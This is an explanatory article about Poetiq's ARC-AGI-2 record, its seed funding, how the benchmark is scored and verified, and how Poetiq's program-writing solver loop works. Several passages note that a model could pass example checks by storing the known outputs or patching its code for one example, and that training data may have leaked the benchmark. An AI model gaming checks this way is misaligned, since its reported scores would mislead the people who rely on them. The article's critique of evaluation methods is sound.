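# Poetiq's ARC-AGI-2 record and its $45.8 million seed round

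## What did Poetiq announce in January 2026, and who is behind it?

Poetiq is an artificial intelligence company in Mountain View, California. Its software works on customers' problems by repeatedly calling another company's AI model and checking and combining the replies. Poetiq does not train large models itself. Shumeet Baluja and Ian Fischer, both former Google DeepMind researchers, founded the company in June 2025. Within six months, its software had taken first place on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles that require inferring an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

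On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it had raised $45.8 million in seed funding. FYRFLY Venture Partners and Surface Ventures co-led the round, and Y Combinator, 468 Capital, Operator Collective, Hico Ventures and Neuron Venture Partners also invested, according to the press release from Poetiq (2026). FYRFLY's law firm, Silicon Legal, gives the same sum and seven investors in *SLS Client FYRFLY Joins Poetiq’s $45.8MM Seed Round*.

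A seed round is usually the first sizeable sum a young company raises from outside investors, who get shares or a right to shares later. It pays for hiring and a first product. Later rounds, which are normally larger, are called Series A, Series B and so on. Most seed rounds raise a few million dollars, so $45.8 million is a lot, although AI start-ups have used the term for much larger rounds in recent years.

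Poetiq did not disclose the valuation that the deal put on the whole company. SiliconANGLE's *Poetiq nabs $45.8M in seed funding for its LLM-enhancing 'meta-system'* (2026), published the day after the announcement, covers the round and the investors but gives no valuation either. Outsiders cannot calculate it without knowing what share of the company the investors bought. A one-fifth stake would imply a valuation of $229 million, and a one-tenth stake would imply $458 million. The size of the round is therefore rather poor evidence of what the backers thought Poetiq was worth, though it is good evidence of how much cash the company had to spend.

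Poetiq is a different company from Poetic, which raised $50 million in June 2026 to automate insurance underwriting and compliance work (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI backs Poetic to automate underwriting and compliance*).

### The founders and the team

Baluja and Fischer are co-chief executives. Baluja has worked in machine learning longer, since 1992 according to Founder Lodge's *Poetiq* (2026), a directory entry. He was chief scientist at Lycos, an early web search company, and chief technology officer of Jamdat Mobile, which made games for phones. He joined Google in 2003, according to siliconindia's *Google's Top Indian Inventors* (2011), so he had apparently left Jamdat before it went public in 2004. At Google he started the company's mobile work and a computer vision research group, and he helped create YouTube's copyright system. Poetiq credits him with contributions to more than 170 patents.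 He has also written a novel, *The Silicon Jungle*.

According to the press release, Baluja spent 21 years "with Google DeepMind". This is imprecise, because Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so he must have worked for Google itself for the first decade or so. Brannan, in *Poetiq*, a profile for the investor Operator Collective, uses the more accurate "Google /DeepMind".

Fischer came to AI research from computer security and systems software. According to Heavybit, a start-up programme that his next company, Apportable, joined, he worked at IBM and co-founded Usable Security Systems, a security company that another firm bought in 2011. He founded Apportable with Collin Jackson that same year and was its chief technology officer. Its software let iPhone apps run on Android phones without extensive changes to their code.

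Google took over Apportable's team in 2015 in an "acqui-hire", a purchase made mainly for the staff, and Fischer started at Google that May, according to VentureBeat's *Google secretly acqui-hired mobile app development startup Apportable*. Here too Poetiq's release names Google DeepMind as the buyer, while VentureBeat's sources described a purchase by Google. Fischer first joined a robotics team at Google Research, found hardware difficult and switched to machine learning, according to *The Age of AI* (2026), a write-up of his March 2026 account of the company. Apportable had also gone through the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, so at least one of Poetiq's investors had backed Fischer before.

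The whole team numbered six when the company announced the round, so it had raised about $7.6 million per person. SiliconANGLE reported that several of the others had also been researchers at Google. The team had grown to seven by March.

### From founding to funding

The main dates up to the announcement are these:

- June 2025: Baluja and Fischer found Poetiq.
- 20 November 2025: Poetiq publishes its first results on the ARC-AGI benchmarks. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) describes them as preliminary.
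- 5 December 2025: ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the benchmark, announces that it has verified a score of 54% for Poetiq's software running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro.
- Later in December 2025: OpenAI releases a new model, GPT-5.2. Poetiq plugs it in and reports 75%, this time on puzzles that anyone can download. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) covers the result in an update on 25 December.
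- 29 January 2026: Poetiq announces the seed round.

The exact date of the verification comes from ARC Prize's blog index, since Poetiq's release gives only "early December". The 54% and 75% figures come from different sets of puzzles, and Poetiq measured the 75% itself.

Poetiq has given two dates for its emergence from "stealth", the period in which a start-up works without publicity. The subheading of its January press release links the emergence to the funding, while a company post from May 2026 dates it to November 2025, when Poetiq published its first benchmark results. November fits the rest of the record better. Poetiq (2025) calls the November article its "launch post" in the notes to its published code, and the technology press had been covering the company for two months before it announced the funding in January.

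### One model, with and without a harness

Poetiq's product makes sense only against the way companies normally use AI models, and that takes a few terms.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. It produces text or code in response to a prompt, which is a written request from a person or a program. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are LLMs. Training produces the model's weights, a huge collection of numbers that determine how it responds.

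Most businesses never have a copy of those weights. They use the model through an API (application programming interface). Their software sends a prompt over the internet to the maker's computers and receives a reply, and the business pays for the amount of text sent and received. Poetiq also uses models this way, so anyone rerunning its published benchmark code must supply their own API keys, the credentials that identify the account a provider such as Google should charge.

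If a base model, the LLM as its maker supplies it, does badly at a job, one remedy is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on examples of the job. The result is a specialised copy of that one model. When the maker releases a better model, the copy's owner has to decide whether to pay for the training again.

The other remedy is to build a harness, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A harness is the code and prompts around a base model. It determines what to ask, runs and checks the replies, and assembles an answer. The simplest harness would be a few lines of code that send the same question three times and keep the most common reply. Since a harness only sends prompts and reads replies, its owner can in principle use it with a new model on the day that model is released.

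An experiment that both founders worked on at Google DeepMind gives a fairly clean measure of how much difference that can make for one everyday task, planning a trip. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), published five months before Poetiq existed, used requests such as a five-day trip from Seattle to Los Angeles and San Diego on $800, with at least one Japanese dinner and, if possible, private hotel rooms. The base model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models at the time. When it was asked once, its plan met every requirement in 5.6% of cases.

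The researchers then put the same model, with no fine-tuning, inside a harness they named Mind Evolution. It works roughly as follows:

1. The harness asks the model for a number of separate draft itineraries.
2. An ordinary computer program reads each draft, scores it and lists its faults, such as a total over budget or a missing dinner.
3. The harness sends the draft and the list of faults back to the model, with instructions to analyse the problems in the role of a critic and then to write a better plan in the role of an author.
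4. Drafts with higher scores have a better chance of going through to the next round, where the model also combines several of them into one.
5. The process stops when a plan passes every check, or after ten rounds, in which case the harness returns the best plan so far.

With this harness the success rate went from 5.6% to 95.6%.

Lee and colleagues also tried a much simpler harness, which requested up to 800 independent plans and stopped at the first one that passed the checks. It reached 55.6%, so more than half of the gain came from trying many times with a reliable way to recognise a good answer. The remaining 40 points came from feeding the faults back and improving the drafts. On a second task, scheduling meetings, the three corresponding figures were 20.8%, 69.4% and 85.0%, so the simpler harness accounted for an even larger share of the gain.

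Mind Evolution can generate up to 800 candidate plans for one request, and each requires a model call that someone has to pay for. It also needs a checking program, which the researchers had to write for each kind of task. They reasonably point out that checking a travel plan is much easier than producing one. But many tasks that businesses want done have no such checker, and the paper leaves noisier kinds of feedback, such as a model grading its own work, to future research.

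### What a client would get

In the trip-planning experiment, people designed the harness, including the critic and author roles, the number of rounds and the wording of the prompts. Poetiq offers to automate that design work.

A client brings a problem and a few hundred examples of it. Poetiq's meta-system, its unpublished core software, then generates an agent, a specialised harness that runs on one or more existing models. The meta-system keeps revising the agent to make it more accurate and cheaper to run. Poetiq calls this process "recursive self-improvement", a term that has historically referred to much more ambitious ideas in AI. Brannan says the process takes hours or days, compared with weeks for reinforcement learning, a form of further training that rewards a model for good answers.

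According to SiliconANGLE, the finished agent drafts an answer to a task, collects feedback on the draft and has the underlying LLM improve it. For complicated requests, it may first prompt the model with a series of questions. It also tests when to stop, so that the client doesn't pay for further calls once the answer is good enough. This matters commercially because a harness that calls a model many times can easily cost more than it is worth.

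A company that has already built an agent can bring it to Poetiq, which will try to improve its prompts and the code that governs how it approaches a problem. The agents can run on commercial models, open-source models or a company's own in-house model. In *The Age of AI*, Fischer compares the harness to "stilts" because it is supposed to improve on whatever the base model can already do.

Poetiq says it uses a few hundred examples, whereas fine-tuning or reinforcement learning requires "thousands or millions." Poetiq has a commercial interest in this comparison. People do fine-tune models on a few hundred examples, with mixed results, and how the two methods compare on the same small set has to be measured case by case. Poetiq's stronger selling point is that a client doesn't need access to a model's weights or the computing power to retrain it.

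In January 2026, the product was still mostly a plan. The press release doesn't include a price or any customer names. Brannan reported that Poetiq was hiring scientists and engineers to make the meta-system easier for enterprise customers to use. In March the company still had not released it publicly, though start-ups with a hard enough problem could apply for early access.

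## What does ARC-AGI-2 test, and how is a score on it produced?

ARC-AGI-2 is a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle has a few worked examples, usually three, and at least one new input grid to solve. Each example pairs an input grid with an output grid, and the same unstated rule turns every input into its output. The test-taker has to infer the rule and build the output grid for the new input, including choosing its height and width. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colours. An answer earns no credit if any cell is wrong.

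Here is a small invented puzzle. Every input is a black grid, five cells by five, with two horizontal bars on it.

- Example 1: a red bar three cells long lies above a blue bar two cells long. The output is a single row of three blue cells.
- Example 2: a yellow bar one cell long lies above a green bar four cells long. The output is a single row of four yellow cells.
- New input: an orange bar two cells long lies above a grey bar five cells long.

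Example 1 alone fits several rules. The output might take its length from the upper bar and its colour from the lower one, or its length from the longer bar and its colour from the shorter one. Example 2 eliminates the first rule, which would give one green cell, so the answer is a row of five orange cells.

People see these puzzles as pictures, but the files contain rows of digits from 0 to 9, and the colour for each digit is arbitrary, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* explains. An LLM can therefore receive a puzzle as plain text.

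### Why there is a second version

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the original puzzles in 2019. He argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a particular task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. For example, a chess program can beat every human and be useless at anything else. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system uses its existing knowledge and new experience to gain skill at tasks it hasn't seen before.

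That definition explains the odd format. Every puzzle has its own rule, so practicing on one should not reveal the rule of the next, and the examples are too few for ordinary statistical learning. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children acquire very early: objects persist, small quantities can be counted, and shapes can be symmetrical or lie inside one another. They require no language or facts about the world.

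Chollet acknowledged that nobody had established whether a high score on his test predicts success at anything else. He expected a program that solved the puzzles to be useful for a wide range of human tasks, but called this "highly speculative".

The 2019 set, now called ARC-AGI-1, remained hard for AI systems for about five years. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes how scores rose. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the hidden puzzles. By early 2024, developers had scaled up base LLMs more than 10,000-fold, but the best score was only about 34%. Later that year, a competition team reached 53.5% with a method that adapts the model to each puzzle while solving it. Then a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle.

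By then the test was becoming less useful for telling systems apart. Together, the 2020 entries had solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by brute-force search through possible programs, so anyone with enough computing power could solve nearly half. Able people could solve over 97% without much effort, which left little room to measure higher ability. Competitors had also received roughly 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden puzzles over the years, and each score may have revealed a little about the puzzles. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of the original puzzles, describes ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated.

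ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the format, threw out every evaluation puzzle that a 2020 entry had solved, and added new ones aimed at things that reasoning models did badly:

- Applying several rules at once. In one puzzle the test-taker must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole of the same shape.
- Working through steps in order, where the position of each object depends on where the previous one ended up.
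- Changing the rule according to context, such as stacking shapes on the left or the right depending on the colour of their outline.
- Reading symbols that only have a meaning within that puzzle. In one, small rectangles with holes act as a key: they give the colour for every shape with the same number of holes.

The effect on AI scores was drastic. Chollet and colleagues published these results in May 2025:

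| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium reasoning) | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| ARChitects, winners of the 2024 competition | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o4-mini (medium reasoning) | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| Icecuber, winner of the 2020 competition | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.7 | 21.2% | 0.9% |

ARC Prize treats any score below 5% as noise, so the order of the right-hand column means very little. By its figures, ordinary people found the new puzzles only slightly harder, averaging 60% against 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, though the older figure comes from public puzzles that were easier than the hidden ones. AI scores later rose, and by November 2025 the best competition entry had reached 24%, at 20 cents per puzzle.

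### Four sets of puzzles

| Set | Puzzles | Who can run it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | Anyone | Developing and training systems |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Anyone | Testing one's own system |
| Semi-private evaluation | 120 | ARC Prize | Verified scores, and interim competition scores |
| Private evaluation | 120 | ARC Prize | Final competition ranking |

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, give 400 training puzzles, but the public repository has 1,000.

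ARC Prize can test commercial models such as Gemini and Claude only through an API, so it cannot keep the semi-private puzzles completely secret. Competition entries run without internet access, so ARC Prize can guard the private set much more closely.

A score on one set of puzzles is a guide to performance on another only if the sets are equally hard, and those in ARC-AGI-1 were not. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that Icecuber scored 39% on the public puzzles and 17% on the semi-private ones, while GPT-4o scored 9% and 5%. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers tested every candidate puzzle on people and divided the puzzles so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the three evaluation sets.

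This calibration makes the sets equally hard for people, who haven't seen any of the puzzles before, but an LLM may have seen some of them. According to Chollet and colleagues, new puzzles went preferentially into the hidden sets, and already public ones stayed public. ARC Prize also used AI results in the calibration, but AI systems scored so close to zero in early 2025 that their scores could hardly have shown a difference between the sets. A result on the public set, such as Poetiq's 75%, could therefore be too high even though the calibration was sound.

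### From answers to a score

The test-taker gets two attempts at each test input (Chollet's original rules allowed three). ARC Prize (2025) says in its launch announcement that it allows two because some puzzles are deliberately ambiguous and others may contain unnoticed mistakes. Suppose the new input in the invented puzzle had three bars. The examples would not show whether the colour comes from the shortest bar or the middle one, so the test-taker could use one attempt for each reading. A harness can produce any number of drafts but submit only two.

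Some puzzles have more than one test input. Of the candidate puzzles that ARC Prize tested on people, 68% had one test input, 29% had two, and the rest had three or four. The sources conflict on how to score puzzles with more than one. ARC Prize's repository, *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, counts a puzzle as solved only if every test output is right. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* averages over all test outputs, which gives partial credit.

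Scores on the verified leaderboard apparently include partial credit too. In December 2025 its top commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. Solving a whole number of the 120 puzzles can't give that score, since 45 would be 37.5% and 46 would be 38.3%.

ARC Prize reports a cost per task beside each score because enough brute-force search could eventually solve the puzzles, and because Chollet defines intelligence in terms of efficiency. Model makers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, with separate prices for text sent and text received. ARC Prize multiplies the tokens in each call by the maker's public prices, adds up the cost of all the calls and divides the total by the number of puzzles. *Testing systems with ARC-AGI* (2024), ARC Prize's guide to its benchmarking code, uses GPT-4o as an example, at $5 per million tokens sent and $15 per million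 received. At those prices, a puzzle that needed 20,000 tokens of prompts and 60,000 tokens of replies would cost 10 cents plus 90 cents, or $1.

For a harness, the cost figure includes every draft and correction, but not the cost of designing the harness or training the underlying model.

### Two human baselines

ARC Prize's figures for human performance come from sessions with 407 people in San Diego. The participants had many different occupations and worked alone at computers for 90 minutes. Each received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for every puzzle solved. About nine or ten people tried each puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), ARC Prize's summary of the study.

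The launch announcement reported two human results, 60% and 100%. The 60% is the average test-taker's score (the repository gives 66% for the public evaluation set). The 100% means that each puzzle was solved by at least two people within two attempts, not that any one person solved them all. ARC Prize dropped candidate puzzles that failed this requirement, so the figure had to be 100%. If two of the ten people who try a puzzle solve it, the puzzle counts as 20% towards the average and as fully solved towards the 100%.

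Whether a system is "above the human baseline" therefore depends on which baseline is used. A score of 75% is 15 points above the average person's 60% and 25 points below the panel's 100%. Poetiq's verified score of 54% is below both.

Neither figure measures how well one careful adult would do with plenty of time. The average is probably too low, because Chollet and colleagues counted any puzzle that a participant looked at for more than five seconds as an attempt, and people paid per solution in a fixed session had good reason to skip the hard ones. The 100% is too high, because it pools the successes of many people. The equivalent for machines would be to run ten AI systems and credit every puzzle that at least two of them solved. The initial screening was also a little lenient, since a puzzle with several test inputs could pass if two people solved just one of them.

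### What verification covers

Anyone can run the public set and announce the result. ARC Prize launched ARC Prize Verified in November 2025 because self-reported scores were based on puzzles, prompts and methods too different to allow comparison. Its announcement lists early-stage fundraising among the reasons organisations want to publicise their scores.

For models from the big AI companies, ARC Prize runs the test itself and gives the model no tools, such as web search or the ability to run code. A harness from a small company takes a different route. The current policy, which lists Poetiq's entry as an example, works like this:

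1. The developer publishes the complete code and packages it to run on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions.
2. ARC Prize reviews the code to make sure that it does not log sensitive information or send data to unknown services.
3. ARC Prize swaps in the semi-private puzzles and runs the code once, using its own accounts with the model makers. The run has to finish within 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000, or about $83 per puzzle.
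4. ARC Prize accepts the score if it is within three percentage points of the score on the public set.

This prevents the developer from inflating the score by writing in the answers, picking the best of several runs or choosing which puzzles to report.

It does not remove chance. If the 120 puzzles are a random sample of the puzzles ARC Prize might have written, a score of 54% has a standard error of about 4.5 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 63%. A legitimate system's scores on two such sets would usually differ by more than three points. The three-point rule must therefore reject many legitimate runs, unless the calibration matched the sets much more closely than a random split would.

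In November 2025, five AI labs began donating to ARC Prize, which tests AI labs' models. ARC Prize says donors have no influence over testing and get no privileged access to the hidden puzzles. A panel of outside academics reviews its methods, but not every result.

Contamination is harder to deal with. ARC Prize bars model makers from keeping the semi-private puzzles but acknowledges that some could still leak. A model can also benefit from training on puzzles that only resemble the hidden ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its next benchmark, describes how a developer could do this: have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times.

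ARC Prize believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its staff saw the model write "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. Those are the standard colours for these digits in ARC puzzles, but the prompt contained only digits and did not mention ARC. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the training data included a good deal of ARC material, but cannot say how much it raised the scores. Poetiq's verified run used a model from the same family, Gemini 3 Pro, and auditing the harness's code could not reveal what that model had learned in training.

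## How does the solver that Poetiq published work?

Poetiq's ARC-AGI solver prompts a model to write a short Python program that applies a puzzle's rule, runs the program on the example grids and shows the model any errors in the output. It repeats this until a program reproduces every example, for up to ten rounds. Several copies can work on the same puzzle at once, and a vote among them determines which answers to submit.

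Poetiq (2025) published the solver's code in November 2025 under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. According to the accompanying notes, *SOTA Reasoning on ARC-AGI* (Poetiq, 2025), the code reproduces the company's Gemini 3 results on the public puzzles. The solver is only for ARC puzzles. The Decoder reported that when an observer objected that the approach might not transfer to real applications, Poetiq agreed that the solver is specialised but said the meta-system behind it is general.

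### One round of the loop

Each round starts with a new prompt. The solver writes the example pairs and the new input as rows of digits, and adds instructions to write a Python function that turns any input grid into the right output grid. It shuffles the examples every time. Their order doesn't affect the rule, but a new order may lead the model to a different first guess. The solver sets the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choices, to 1.0, so even an identical prompt would usually produce a different program.

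Poetiq's solver sends each prompt as a single message, with no conversation history and no tools. The model therefore can't run the program it writes, and its only information about earlier rounds is what the solver has copied into the new prompt.

The solver extracts the program from the reply and runs it on every example input and on the new input. For each example, it records whether the program's output exactly matches the correct grid, along with a "soft score", the share of cells that are right. If every example is right, the loop ends and the solver keeps the program's answer to the new input.

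If the program gets any example wrong, the solver saves the program with a report on its mistakes. For each wrong cell, the report shows the value the program produced and the correct value. Imbue's ARC solver, which came out a few months later, also highlights the wrong cells for the model (Imbue, 2026).

The next prompt contains up to five earlier programs with their reports, ordered from worst to best. A setting can leave some of them out at random, but Poetiq has set it to keep them all. Imbue's solver instead picks one earlier program to modify, and programs with better scores are more likely to be chosen. Tang, Hu and colleagues treat the choice as a tradeoff between the program that passes the most tests and a less promising one with no repair attempts yet. Poetiq avoids that choice by showing the model several programs at once, which is practical because there are never more than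 nine to choose from.

In outline, the whole procedure looks like this:

```
each solver, working separately:
    attempts = []
    repeat up to 10 times:
        prompt  = instructions + shuffled examples + new input
                  + up to 5 earlier attempts, worst first
        program = the Python code in the model's reply
        run program on the example inputs and the new input
        if every example output is exactly right:
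            return its answer to the new input, marked "passed"
        add program, error report and score to attempts
    return the best attempt's answer, marked "failed"
```

when all solvers have finished:
    group identical answers
    rank groups with a "passed" program first, then by votes
    submit the top two answers
```

### Three configurations

Poetiq calls each parallel copy of the loop an "expert". The word suggests specialists, but in the published settings all the copies use the same model, the same prompt and the same limits. They differ only in the order in which they see the examples and in the chance element in the model's replies. The three Gemini configurations differ only in the number of copies:

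| Configuration | Parallel solvers | Most programs per puzzle | Fewest requests per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-a | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Gemini-3-b | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Gemini-3-c | 8 | 80 | 8 |

The settings file specifies one solver by default, so the code runs Gemini-3-a unless the user changes a line. Poetiq's project page gives the default as "Poetiq 3", a name that doesn't appear in the settings. Anyone rerunning the code should check the number of solvers before comparing scores.

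The solver allows each request up to an hour and retries it once if it times out. If the second try also times out, the solver loses that round, and it stops after 15 timeouts on one puzzle. There is no limit on total time, so in the worst case one solver could spend nearly 20 hours on one puzzle, longer than the 12 hours ARC Prize now allows for a whole verification run. If the model's maker rejects a request because of heavy traffic, the solver waits five seconds and tries again, as often as necessary.

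The code lists nine models it can call, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Changing the model mostly means changing one name in the settings. GPT-5.2 isn't on the list, so repeating the 75% run would need a small addition to the code.

### A puzzle in three rounds

The invented puzzle from the previous section can show how the loop works. Its output has the length of the longer bar and the colour of the shorter one. Example 1 has three red cells above two blue ones, Example 2 has one yellow cell above four green ones, and the new input has two orange cells above five grey ones. ARC encodes green as 3, yellow as 4 and orange as 7.

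1. The model guesses that the output takes its length from the upper bar and its colour from the lower one. The program gets Example 1 right. For Example 2 it produces a single 3, where the correct output is 4 4 4 4. The solver reports that the output has the wrong size.
2. The model reads its program and the report, and changes the rule for the length. The output now takes its length from the longer bar, but still takes its colour from the lower one. For Example 2 the program produces 3 3 3 3. The size is right and every cell is wrong, so the report shows 3/4 in all four places: the program's value, then the correct one.
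3. The model now takes the colour from the shorter bar. Both examples come out right, the loop stops, and the program's answer to the new input is 7 7 7 7 7, five orange cells.

Both programs have a soft score of 0 on Example 2 because neither gets a single cell right, even though the second is closer to the rule. The score alone would show no improvement, but the written report shows the model that the length is now correct and only the colour is wrong.

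Suppose eight solvers work on this puzzle, as in Gemini-3-c. Four find the right rule. Two others settle on a program that takes the colour from the bar that starts further left. This program fits both examples if the shorter bar starts further left in each. But the grey bar in the new input is five cells long and fills its row, so it starts at the left edge, and the program outputs five grey cells.

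A seventh solver finds a program that hard-codes the lengths, drawing three cells if the upper bar is longer and four if the lower one is. It fits both examples and outputs four orange cells for the new input. The eighth solver never gets Example 1 right. Its best program takes the length from the longer bar and the colour from the upper one, which happens to give the correct answer for the new input.

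Poetiq's voting code would rank the answers as follows:

| Answer | Solvers that fit both examples | Failed solvers with the same answer | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five orange cells | 4 | 1 | 5 | First attempt |
| Five grey cells | 2 | 0 | 2 | Second attempt |
| Four orange cells | 1 | 0 | 1 | Not submitted |

The eighth solver gets a vote because Poetiq turned on a setting that counts a failed program when its answer matches a successful program's. This makes some sense, since a program can get one example wrong and still have most of the rule right.

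A failed program can only support an answer in this way. If seven failed solvers give the same answer and one successful solver gives a different one, the successful solver's answer still ranks first. Answers that only failed programs gave rank below all others and are ordered by number of votes, then by soft score. A tie between two successful answers goes to the one from the lower-numbered solver, which is effectively arbitrary.

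ARC allows two attempts, so the right answer only has to come first or second in the vote. The vote therefore matters only when the solvers produce at least three different answers. Gemini-3-a uses one solver, so it produces a single answer and has no real use for the second attempt.

On a puzzle with two new inputs, solvers count as agreeing only if their answers match on both. An answer that most solvers gave for one input can therefore lose if they disagreed about the other, which could lower the score by a few points where scoring gives partial credit.

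### Why the examples make a good checker

The program that produces the new output grid can be checked by running it on the puzzle's examples, whose outputs are known. If the LLM wrote the grid directly instead, nobody could check it without knowing the answer. The trip-planning harness needed a specially written checker, but in an ARC puzzle the examples serve that purpose.

Comparing a program's output with the correct grid is also a strict check. There are 10^100 ways to colour a ten-by-ten grid, so a program is very unlikely to produce the right one by accident, let alone for three examples. The comparison takes almost no computation and doesn't rely on a model to evaluate its own work.

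Poetiq's published solver only writes programs, and some rules are hard to put into code. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of neural network in two ways, once to write programs for ARC puzzles and once to predict the output grid directly. The two versions solved different puzzles even though they had learned from the same ones. Programs did better when the rule required exact calculation or a combination of several ideas, while direct prediction did better with fuzzier visual patterns.

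A program that gets every example right may still have the wrong rule. *The First Prompt Counts the Most!* (2024), a study of code generation, points out that a handful of input-output pairs covers very few of the inputs a program might have to handle. Many programs give the same outputs on three grids and differ on the fourth, like the ones in the worked puzzle that looked for the leftmost bar or hard-coded the lengths.

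Another problem is that the model sees the correct example outputs while it is writing. In the extreme case, it could pass the check with a program that contains no rule and just returns stored copies of those outputs. Each report of a mistake also gives the model another chance to patch its program for one example instead of rethinking the rule. The later a program passes, the more reason there is to suspect this kind of patching or storing, but Poetiq's settings give a program that passes in round ten the same vote as one that passes in round one. The code includes an option to break ties by the number of rounds, but Poetiq has left it off.

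The solver runs every program on the new input but judges success only by the examples, so a program that crashes on the new input or returns an absurd grid can still pass. Symbolica (2026) built an agent that works in a continuous Python session, so it can try its program on the new input, look at the result and reconsider the rule if the output seems wrong. Symbolica describes this as a key difference from other solvers that write code.

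Voting makes up for some of this. The right rule always gives the same answer, while wrong rules can give different ones, so correct answers tend to agree more often than wrong ones. But eight copies of one model with one prompt are hardly independent. If the model strongly tends to misread a certain pattern, most of the copies will probably make the same mistake, and the wrong answer will win the vote.

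### "An interface, not the intelligence"

Poetiq describes its method with the phrase "the prompt is an interface, not the intelligence", which TechTalks repeats in its account of the loop. In the code, this means that no single prompt has to get the answer in one go. The solver uses prompts to give the model the puzzle, its earlier programs and the reports on them. Prompts are the only way to pass on this material because the model retains no information between requests.

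Every guess at a puzzle's rule comes from the base model. The solver itself only keeps records, runs programs and compares grids. If the model never produces the right rule, ten rounds of accurate error reports won't supply it.

"Self-auditing" is Poetiq's term for the way the system monitors its own progress and decides when to stop. The published solver does this by comparing its output grids with the example answers. It stops when they all match, or when it runs out of rounds or timeouts. The model doesn't judge whether its work is good enough, which is a strength, because a model can easily be wrong about that. But the check depends on the quality of the examples, and the published code has no other test for tasks without known answers.

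Poetiq has also claimed that its system needs fewer than two requests per ARC problem on average. The Gemini-3-b configuration is set to send at least two requests per puzzle and Gemini-3-c at least eight, so the claim can only describe Gemini-3-a or another setup with a single solver.

Even with one solver, an average below two rounds would be hard to achieve. If one puzzle in nine used all ten rounds and every other puzzle took one, the average would already be two. To stay below that, the solver has to find a program that fits the examples almost immediately on nearly every puzzle. That seems plausible for a strong model on ARC-AGI-1, but much less so on ARC-AGI-2, where even the record run got nearly half the answers wrong.

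It doesn't describe the record run, which cost $30.57 per puzzle, according to TechTalks. Gemini 3 Pro's replies were limited to about 65,000 tokens, and a reply of that length cost roughly 80 cents at Google's price of $12 per million tokens. Even if every reply had been that long, the solver would have needed more than 30 requests per puzzle to reach that cost. Of the three published configurations, only Gemini-3-c is likely to send that many.

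A low number of requests would also mean that refinement contributed little, since most puzzles would end before the model received any feedback. *The First Prompt Counts the Most!* found a similar pattern in some models, where over 95% of the functions they eventually got right were already right in the first round. Those models were weaker, and the later rounds gave them extra examples instead of a cell-by-cell error report, so the result may not apply to Gemini 3 Pro.

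### Earlier solvers of the same kind

Program search for ARC predates Poetiq. Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* traces the LLM version back to Ryan Greenblatt, who in 2024 had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs per puzzle and kept those that fitted the examples. He scored 43% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

Later that year the programmer Jeremy Berman, in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, raised this to 53.6% by adding evolution. His harness had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a first generation of programs and ranked them by how many examples they solved completely, breaking ties by how many cells they got right. It then put the best programs and their mistakes into new prompts, as parents of the next generation. The harness could generate up to 500 programs for one puzzle.

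Poetiq's loop is very similar, but it is smaller, with at most 80 programs, and doesn't organise them into generations. Each solver works on its own list of attempts until one passes.

By 2025 Berman had stopped using Python, and in his next solver, which he describes in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, the model writes the rule as instructions in plain English. The harness collects 30 sets of instructions from the model, has it revise the five best individually, and then has it write up to five more that combine the strongest ones, for at most 40 per puzzle. The solver scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2 with Grok 4 as its base model.

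English can express rules that are awkward to program, such as "complete the damaged pattern". But a computer can't run English instructions, so the model has to apply them to each example. This makes checking slower and more expensive, and a good rule can fail because the model makes a mistake applying it. Poetiq returned to Python, which made checking cheap and exact again.

Eric Pang, another independent developer, focused on reusing programs across puzzles. He credits the work of both Berman and Greenblatt in the repository for his solver, *arc_agi*. His harness saves its best program for each puzzle in a library. For each new puzzle, it finds saved programs that already do fairly well on the examples and adds them to the prompt. According to Context7's *arc agi*, a summary of the code, the library grows automatically after each puzzle.

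Pang's repository includes a library of 538 programs that the harness built up on the training puzzles, and the solver scored 26% on ARC-AGI-2. Poetiq's solver has no such library and starts every puzzle from scratch, so the order of the puzzles makes no difference and it can work on all of them at once.

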